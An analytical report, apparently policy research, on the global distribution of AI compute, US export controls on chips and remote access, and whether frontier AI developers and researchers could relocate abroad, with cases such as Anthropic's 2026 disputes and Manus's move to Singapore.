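In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but the dataset included so few machines at that point that the peak may not be real.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has since used another method, tracing chips through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two methods count different things, so the difference between 75% and 72% does not mean that the American share has fallen. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, shows the American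 share of new compute rising from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smugglers also bring in chips that don't appear in official records. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

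A chip can also be in one country while its owner or user is in another. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. Customers anywhere can rent it. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so the 75% figure does not measure the American share of frontier training. That share could well be higher, but nobody has published a count.

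### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to the computing hardware at each site, excluding cooling. All the sites in the table are in the United States.

| Site | Power, November 2026 (MW) | Planned power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
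| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | below 1,531 | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | below 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | below 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | below 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the first two sites could easily be in the wrong order. It has also called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre, apparently because it ranked sites by computing capacity instead of power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

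Epoch AI's wider survey of data centres covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It concentrates on large sites and leaves out planned ones until construction has started. It therefore omits foreign projects that have only been announced, which is sensible because many announced projects are never built.

Europe has far less to offer a developer. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a March 2026 essay on whether American allies could attract Anthropic, compares the roughly one million Trainium2 chips coming online for the company at a single Amazon project with about 57,000 accelerators in all of EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme. The ratio of about 17 to 1 is only a rough guide to computing power because the chips differ, and it leaves out private data centres in Europe, where a developer would be more likely to rent. Leicht also reports that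 a planned one-gigawatt project in France had only a memorandum of understanding, and that the EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" would open in 2028 at the earliest.

### What ties a training site down

Power is the most obvious constraint. Epoch AI normally assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computing hardware's power draw at peak for the biggest cloud companies, and 40% for others. A site with 1,000 MW of computing hardware therefore needs 1,200 to 1,400 MW, slightly more than the Bitcoin mining that strained Kazakhstan's grid in 2021 used. A developer needs a country that can spare that much power at one place, and a high-voltage connection to deliver it. If a grid connection would take too long, a company can build its own power station next to the data centre. Leicht advises countries that want to attract developers to make this easy by permitting on-site gas turbines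 and small nuclear reactors.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because each new generation of chips does more with the same power. But most of this experience comes from the United States, where builders had suppliers, contractors and utilities used to such projects. A country building its first gigawatt site would probably take longer.

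Cooling raises a data center's power bill, especially in a hot climate, but it does not seem to determine which countries can host one. Some of the fastest recent growth has been in southern Malaysia, almost on the equator.

Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That may not last, because spending by the five big owners of compute was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, which would make them more dependent on lenders and investors. Frances's comparison with Bitcoin mines implies that an AI data centre costs $7–10 million per megawatt, or $7–10 billion for a gigawatt, presumably excluding chips. Before funding one abroad, investors would want to know that the host government will still welcome the tenant in ten years.

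Chips are the scarcest input. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on new AI compute in 2026 and says extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The shortage limits how fast the world's total compute can grow, but not where the chips go. A company could send a chip meant for Indiana to Malaysia within days if a building with power were ready there and the law allowed the shipment.

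### If all new capacity went abroad

Suppose a country has 75 of the world's 100 units of compute, the world total multiplies by 2.5 each year, and a new restriction leads companies to build all new capacity abroad. After one year the country still has 75 units, but the world has 250, so the country's share is 30%. After two years the world has 625 units and the share is 12%. In general, the home share after *t* years is the starting share divided by the annual growth factor raised to the power *t*.

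The growth rate in this example is realistic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that the total stock grew 2.6 times in the most recent year measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

The assumption that everything new goes abroad is not realistic, which is why 30% and 12% show the most that the home share could fall, given that no existing site closes and growth continues at this rate. The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

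| Growth in the world total | Where new capacity goes | Home share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 times a year | All abroad | 30% | 12% |
| 2.5 times a year | All abroad, starting in the second year | 75% | 30% |
| 2.5 times a year | Half abroad | 60% | 54% |
| 3.3 times a year | All abroad | 23% | 7% |
| 1.5 times a year | All abroad | 50% | 33% |

The second row is a better guide to timing than the first because companies have already started building the sites that will open over the next year, and few would abandon a half-finished campus. If two full years of construction were already under way, the share would hardly fall until the third year.

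Foreign countries would also struggle to absorb so much. In the first year of the example they would have to add 150 units, six times what they had at the start. Actual plans are far smaller. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States, Europe and China. It projects that Europe will have 21 GW in 2031, about 5% of the world total, which implies that the total would be around 420 GW and the 24 GW about 6% of it. The forecast warns that these projects are riskier than American or European ones. With Europe at 5%, China at 15% and the rest of the world at 11%, the United States would have roughly 69%. A harsh American restriction would change those plans, but not immediately.

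Growth would probably slow as well. If chips sat in warehouses until buildings abroad were ready, the world total would grow less than 2.5 times, and the home share would fall more slowly, as in the last row.

Domestic demand would keep some data centre construction in the country. Much of the compute runs recommendation systems, business software and finished AI models. A licence requirement for new frontier models would not necessarily restrict these uses, and if it didn't, companies would have no reason to move them abroad.

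But a licence could lose much of its effect long before the national share fell to 30%. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts Anthropic's usage at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is only about 7% of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million. Countries outside the United States already have more than a quarter of the total. Most of that capacity is in use or scattered among smaller sites, and some is in China, but a single developer could move abroad without most of the world's computing capacity moving too.

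### The supply chain behind the chips

China let Bitcoin miners take their machines abroad, but the United States restricts the export of AI chips, and its controls also cover chips that never enter the country.

A country that wanted to supply chips to an AI developer without American permission would have to replace much of the current supply chain. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Production needs three scarce inputs that Epoch AI tracks: TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers, a packaging process that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. China has tried harder than any other country to replace this chain, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia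 in 2026.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government claims authority over a product made entirely abroad if it comes directly from American technology or software, or from equipment designed in the United States. TSMC depends on such technology, so the US government can require a licence for a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia.

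The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose predecessor relaxed the encryption controls in 2000, began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent company. It also required licences for chip exports to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Officials would normally approve licences for the Gulf states and refuse those for China.

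In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a permit that would have let American and some allied companies build data centres around the world without further licences, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A company with this permit could not have moved most of its compute to the Gulf, though it could have moved it to Canada or Norway. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

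The policy towards China has since loosened in one respect. BIS now licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, provided they do not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

### Renting chips in another country

The 2023 controls on China covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not legally buy the chips, and the companies' engineers could stay in Beijing or Hangzhou.

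Estimates differ on how much compute Chinese companies rent this way. ChinaTalk puts it at about a fifth of China's total supply in November 2026, down from its April estimate of more than a third, mainly because it changed its model. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk argues that the share is already a third when counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, the same amount it attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they depend on guesses about who the tenants are.

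Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94% of the foreign computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. For comparison, the world's largest site had about 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

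This is the best evidence that companies can quickly build frontier-scale compute outside the United States. In ten months, a region with little previous role in AI added more than half as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The sites took more than ten months to build because work had started earlier, and Johor has the advantage of being next to Singapore, but nothing about the technology required the sites to be in the United States.

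Washington also keeps considerable control over these sites. Oracle is American, and the American investment firm Bain Capital backs the owner of one of the Johor sites. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

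American pressure on Oracle was effective partly because Oracle does so much business in the United States. The owner of a locally owned data centre would have less American business to lose, but would still need new chips. Existing chips would keep working but would soon fall behind, because the capacity of the best compute sites now doubles every seven months.

Chinese companies were avoiding a foreign government's restriction on what they could buy, while an AI licence would restrict developers in their own country. But the same method would work for a developer avoiding a badly written licence. If the law covered only training on computers inside the United States, a company could keep all its staff in San Francisco and rent chips in Johor.

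### The rule of November 2026

BIS moved to close the rental route on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies with Chinese parents more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk calculates the limit at about 760 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, both a tiny fraction of a frontier training site.

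National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. Foreign data centres need permission to start renting above the limit to Chinese companies, and those already doing so have 90 days to get it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre cannot avoid the rule by renting to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one.

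The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The government can add countries to this list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American developer can therefore still build in Johor without a licence, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore.

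Chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the deal involves only entities that the United States has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Gulf governments have money and energy but need American chips, so Washington can influence which developers they host. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the worldwide expansion.

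How well the November rule will work is uncertain, partly because of its exceptions. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a business with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If the exemption is interpreted generously, much of the capacity at those sites could be exempt. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently rent computing in Virginia instead.

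Its legal basis is also doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access. The House passed a bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A data centre that lost its Chinese tenants could argue in court that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

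Enforcement has been weak so far. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could explain the difference. ChinaTalk's main estimate is that the new rule delays the growth of China's compute by about six months. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops. Smuggling and lax licensing would shorten the delay.

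These controls would help the United States enforce an AI licence, and few other governments could copy them. If Britain restricted AI training and a developer moved to Norway, Britain could not stop Nvidia from supplying it. The United States could probably block supplies to a developer that left, but its current rules target China, and officials would have to rewrite them to stop an American company from building in a friendly country.

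### More efficient and more scattered training

Control over large data centres matters less if developers can train dangerous models without them. Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after, few enough to fit in ordinary data centres in dozens of countries.

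Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). However, the saving in training compute could be much smaller than 90-fold, because compute also depends on the amount of data. A small model may also match a large one on some tests but do much worse on unfamiliar work.

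A developer with a huge data centre can also use efficiency improvements to build a still better model. These improvements therefore mainly weaken control over any fixed level of capability, and do little to weaken control over the most capable models of the day. If models become dangerous at a certain level, a country that hosts most of the compute can control who builds them for perhaps a few years after the first developer does. That period may be shorter if developers abroad can steal a finished model or train their own on its answers.

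Distributed training weakens a different constraint, the need for one enormous site. Several data centres each train a copy of the model on part of the data, then combine what the copies have learned. This requires them to exchange a lot of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. Such a link is far too slow for conventional training, which combines the copies at every step, often every few seconds. If the sites combined them only once every 5,000 seconds, the transfer would add about 3% to the training time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

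A developer could then use five 200-MW sites instead of one gigawatt site, perhaps in countries whose grids could not support a gigawatt in one place. These sites would also be harder for regulators to spot. Epoch AI, whose survey relies heavily on satellite images, has much more difficulty locating data centres below about 100 MW. The November rule seems designed with this in mind, because its limit on computing power applies to linked data centres as a group. Splitting a training run does not reduce the total number of chips it needs, so the United States could still refuse to license the chips if officials realised the sites were working together.

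## Whether frontier AI companies and researchers could leave

In 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from military work, and later ordered it to keep its best models from foreigners. Both measures gave the company reason to consider leaving the country, and a European government tried to attract it each time. Anthropic sued over the first measure, complied with the second and kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

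### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work. OpenAI soon took Anthropic's place in a deal that OpenAI's own chief executive thought looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

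British officials then drew up proposals for Anthropic, ranging from a bigger London office to a dual listing of its shares in London and New York. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that they planned to present these to Amodei when he visited in late May. Neither a bigger office nor a dual listing would have taken the company out of the US government's reach.

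Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California called the company's designation as a supply-chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the court believed a supplier's limits on military use of its product can be a supply-chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. Defence contractors therefore still had to keep Claude out of the work covered by the second designation.

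Anthropic could still train and sell models after losing the Pentagon as a customer, so its decision to stay is weak evidence of what a developer would do if a licensing authority refused to let it train its next model.

### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting flaws in software, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around those safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

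The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

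In late June, the order prompted Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, to write to the European Commission suggesting that the EU explore establishing Anthropic in Europe, with "legal certainty, market access, capital" and suitable values. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the letter to the loss of access to Fable and Mythos, not to the Pentagon dispute. Pröll conceded that people would doubt the plan. Anthropic had not commented when StartupCafe reported the proposal in *Austria propune ca UE să găzduiască Anthropic (Claude), după restricţiile SUA*.

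Leicht had warned against such public offers in March. He argued that Anthropic could not use them as leverage because the administration knew the company couldn't leave, and that Anthropic might have to reject them loudly to avoid further retaliation. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* also describes the plan as unrealistic, but notes that American developers need European revenue to pay for training and data centres. That gives Europe some influence over what they do there, though not enough to make them move.

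Foreign rivals used the order in their marketing, as European encryption companies had done with earlier American export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model the next day and promoted it as available across borders. A Japanese developer, Sakana, advertised frontier capability without "the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have been building its model before the order, although the order may have affected the timing of the release and certainly gave the company a selling point. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models reached about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. That rise began in late 2024, so most of it must have come before June.

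Anthropic, the company with the strongest recent grievance against Washington, objected to the procedure more than to government control itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, which is close to a licensing regime. There is therefore little reason to assume that any such regime would make Anthropic want to leave, although a developer can support one in principle and still object when officials refuse its own model.

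### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus, a Chinese start-up, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. It took about 40 technical staff with it and laid off most of its remaining employees in China. In March it had released a popular AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. In December Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

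American restrictions on Chinese companies probably explain Manus's move to Singapore better than Chinese restrictions on AI do. Manus had raised money from Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment fund, a few months after new US rules limited American investment in Chinese AI. Its agent also relied on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. A company in Singapore could raise American money and use American models more easily, and Meta would have had more trouble buying a company based in Beijing.

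The Chinese government did not accept that the company had left its jurisdiction. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, newspapers reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it.

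Moving its legal seat did not protect Manus, because its founders were still within the Chinese government's reach. But Beijing intervened months after the engineers had left, and an order to reverse a sale cannot make them return or forget what they know. Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it built its product on other companies' models and did not need a huge data centre to train its own.

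### Earlier threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin, kept selling in Europe and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Legislators had changed the draft in the meantime, so his threat may have been sincere when he made it. Leaving would have meant giving up customers rather than moving research, because OpenAI already did its research mainly in California.

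Developers and investors gave similar warnings in 2024 about a California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state to sue them over certain catastrophic harms. OpenAI argued in a letter that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving elsewhere would not exempt a company, because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the warnings were never tested.

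A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. The law took effect in January 2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic moved its headquarters out of San Francisco. This resembles the case of Coinbase, which talked about relocating and then stayed. But SB 53 is a poor test of how developers would respond to a strict rule, because writing a safety plan costs very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

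### The argument that American developers cannot leave

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written after the Pentagon dispute but before the June order, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research argues that companies probably couldn't carry out threats to leave the country. To escape the US government's influence altogether, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and Redwood thinks the president could block most of this without asking Congress.

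Under export law, a company that ships its own controlled chips to a new site abroad is exporting them, even if nobody buys them. If it left the chips behind, it could also have trouble replacing them, because the government could press foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology to stop supplying it.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company moving to another country would at some point need a foreign landlord, bank or buyer, and the president could block those transactions. Violating IEEPA can lead to prison.

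Redwood thinks a secret move would be practically impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier developer would need millions. American cloud companies, banks and shippers could face prosecution if they helped, so the company would have to do nearly everything alone.

The staff could still leave with their savings and start again abroad, a strategy Redwood calls "cut losses and escape". But they would lose their models, their American investors and, in practice, most international banks, which need access to the United States. Redwood expects this to destroy the company's competitive position unless it started far ahead.

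Leicht adds an obstacle that would exist even if the government did nothing. In March he described Anthropic as preparing to go public and hoping to do so before OpenAI, because many investors wanted their first direct stake in a leading AI developer. A move would force Anthropic to explain its plans to investors again, probably for a listing on an exchange with less money available, and OpenAI would list first. This obstacle would shrink once both companies had listed, but a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres will need large capital markets for years.

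The argument is persuasive about a whole company leaving in one visible step, but weaker for smaller moves. Leicht himself wants American developers to put a sizeable minority of their compute and business in allied democracies, as insurance against the US government, and he advises those countries to present this as investment in American firms. The administration might welcome such diversification, but it would also make a later departure easier. Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but officials would find it harder to tell when a company had begun to leave.

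### Moving the headquarters and renting American chips

A developer might keep using American data centres after moving its legal seat abroad. For example, it could reincorporate in Ireland while keeping its engineers in San Francisco and renting chips in Indiana, without having to move hardware or build power stations. If a licensing law applied only to companies incorporated in the United States, it would no longer cover the developer, even though the developer's work had not changed or moved.

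This does not refute Redwood's argument, which is about escaping American power altogether. Changing its legal seat would free a company only from a badly drafted law, because a rule based on where training takes place would still apply to it.

Leicht thinks Washington could also restrict a departed company's access to American data centres. The legal basis for that is doubtful, as it is for the November rule on remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

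### Whether export law covers model weights

Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the most valuable thing a departing developer could take, because anyone who has them and enough compute can run a copy of the model. They also fit on a few hard drives. Redwood states that moving this intellectual property would be illegal, but this claim was probably too strong when it was written.

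The AI Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. No specific control on weights was therefore in effect when Redwood made its argument. The president would first have had to create one or invoke his emergency powers.

The June order showed how quickly officials could impose a licence requirement. They used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without the usual public consultation. Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter required a licence for any export of Mythos or Fable and for any access by foreigners. A developer planning to move its weights abroad could not rely on the absence of a rule, because officials might impose one before the move.

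Lawyers have mainly criticised the order for treating a foreigner's use of a chatbot as an export. Someone who sends a question to Claude gets an answer but never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A developer moving abroad would have to send the weights abroad too, and the government has a stronger case for treating that as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

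Even so, a similar letter might not stop a move to a friendly country. One of the original letter's two legal grounds concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it would hardly apply to a laboratory in Canada. The other, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better. But Mayer Brown points out that the law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

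Export law also exempts software that its maker has published. A developer that published its weights could take them anywhere, but its competitors could use them too. This would suit an open-source developer better than one that makes money by keeping its models private.

The Commerce Department later withdrew the licence requirement for Fable and Mythos. In principle, Anthropic could send the models' weights abroad again unless another control applied. However, officials could issue a new letter the same day.

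### Courts and political will

Courts could narrow these powers. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. The order ended a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The customer also argued that Fable counts as "informational materials", which IEEPA does not let the president restrict. If a court accepted this argument for model weights, the president could not use IEEPA to stop a company from sending them abroad, though he might still be able to block its payments.

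A recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs limited his use of emergency powers. Redwood considers it a poor guide to whether he could stop companies from relocating, because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions like blocking a transaction. That seems right, since the International Emergency Economic Powers Act expressly lets the president block transactions.

Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited about six months to win in California, and the other designation was still in force afterwards. A frontier developer that lost access to its chips or bank accounts for six months would fall behind even if it eventually won. The risk of delay may therefore deter a company from leaving even when the government's legal case is weak.

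The government might still not choose to use its powers. The administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, so it is less clear that it would stop a company from moving to France. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departing developer would take profits and strategic advantage with it. The government could also resume chip controls later, but could not easily force a company to come back.

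The events of 2026 mostly support Redwood on this point. The administration blacklisted a leading developer over contract terms and disabled its best models over a disputed security flaw. A decision to leave would be a greater provocation than either dispute. The quick reversal in June suggests officials also care about the damage to American industry, which would give a departing company some room to negotiate. A government that had just passed an AI licensing law would have a further reason to act, because letting one developer avoid the law by leaving would encourage others to follow.

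Few other countries have this power over chips and banks, so Redwood's conclusion applies to the United States and perhaps to China, which used its own powers against Manus.

### Where AI researchers train, work and move

Researchers can leave the United States far more easily than companies can, and many of them came from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the country's top-tier AI researchers had trained in other countries. They also report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born.

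MacroPolo classified researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they earned their first degrees. The two-thirds figure appears to come from its 2019 sample. In its most recent sample, from 2022, about 37% of top-tier researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States and 38% in China.

The share of top-tier researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in the 2019 sample to 42% in the 2022 sample, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. The number working in the United States probably still rose, because NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019. The falling share therefore does not show that researchers were leaving. China was training more researchers and keeping more of them. The data are also several years old, and leading developers now publish much less of their work, so conference authors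 are an increasingly poor guide to who builds frontier models.

A later study by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace provides better evidence of movement because it followed individuals. It traced 100 top Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, after six years of worsening relations between the United States and China, 87 of them were still at American institutions. The sample is small and leaves out people who arrived later and may be less settled.

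American policy has made it harder for new researchers to come. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications for workers outside the country. Many technology companies use these visas to hire skilled foreigners. A frontier developer can afford the fee for a star researcher, but a university or a small company often cannot. The fee mainly keeps people from arriving, and some of them will do the same research elsewhere, which can increase foreign capability even if no one leaves the United States.

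Export controls meant to keep AI models in the country could drive some of the people who build them abroad, as political uncertainty may have done to the stem-cell biologist Roger Pedersen. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on model weights would make it very difficult for American developers to employ foreign researchers, including some of those needed to fix the models' security problems. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the June order locked out most of the developers' engineers. That is probably an exaggeration, because the rule does not treat permanent residents or naturalised citizens as foreigners, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

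China also restricts movement directly. In 2025 newspapers reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some employees of the developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Such limits can keep people in the country, but they give researchers abroad a reason not to return. The United States has no comparable general power to stop its citizens from taking jobs abroad, and Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave.

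### How many people a new frontier programme would need

No study gives a minimum number of researchers needed to start a frontier AI company, but several companies started with small teams. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude model to the public in March 2023. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with a founding team of about a dozen, and within two years its Grok 3 was competitive with the leading models. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It produced capable models in its first year but has not led the field.

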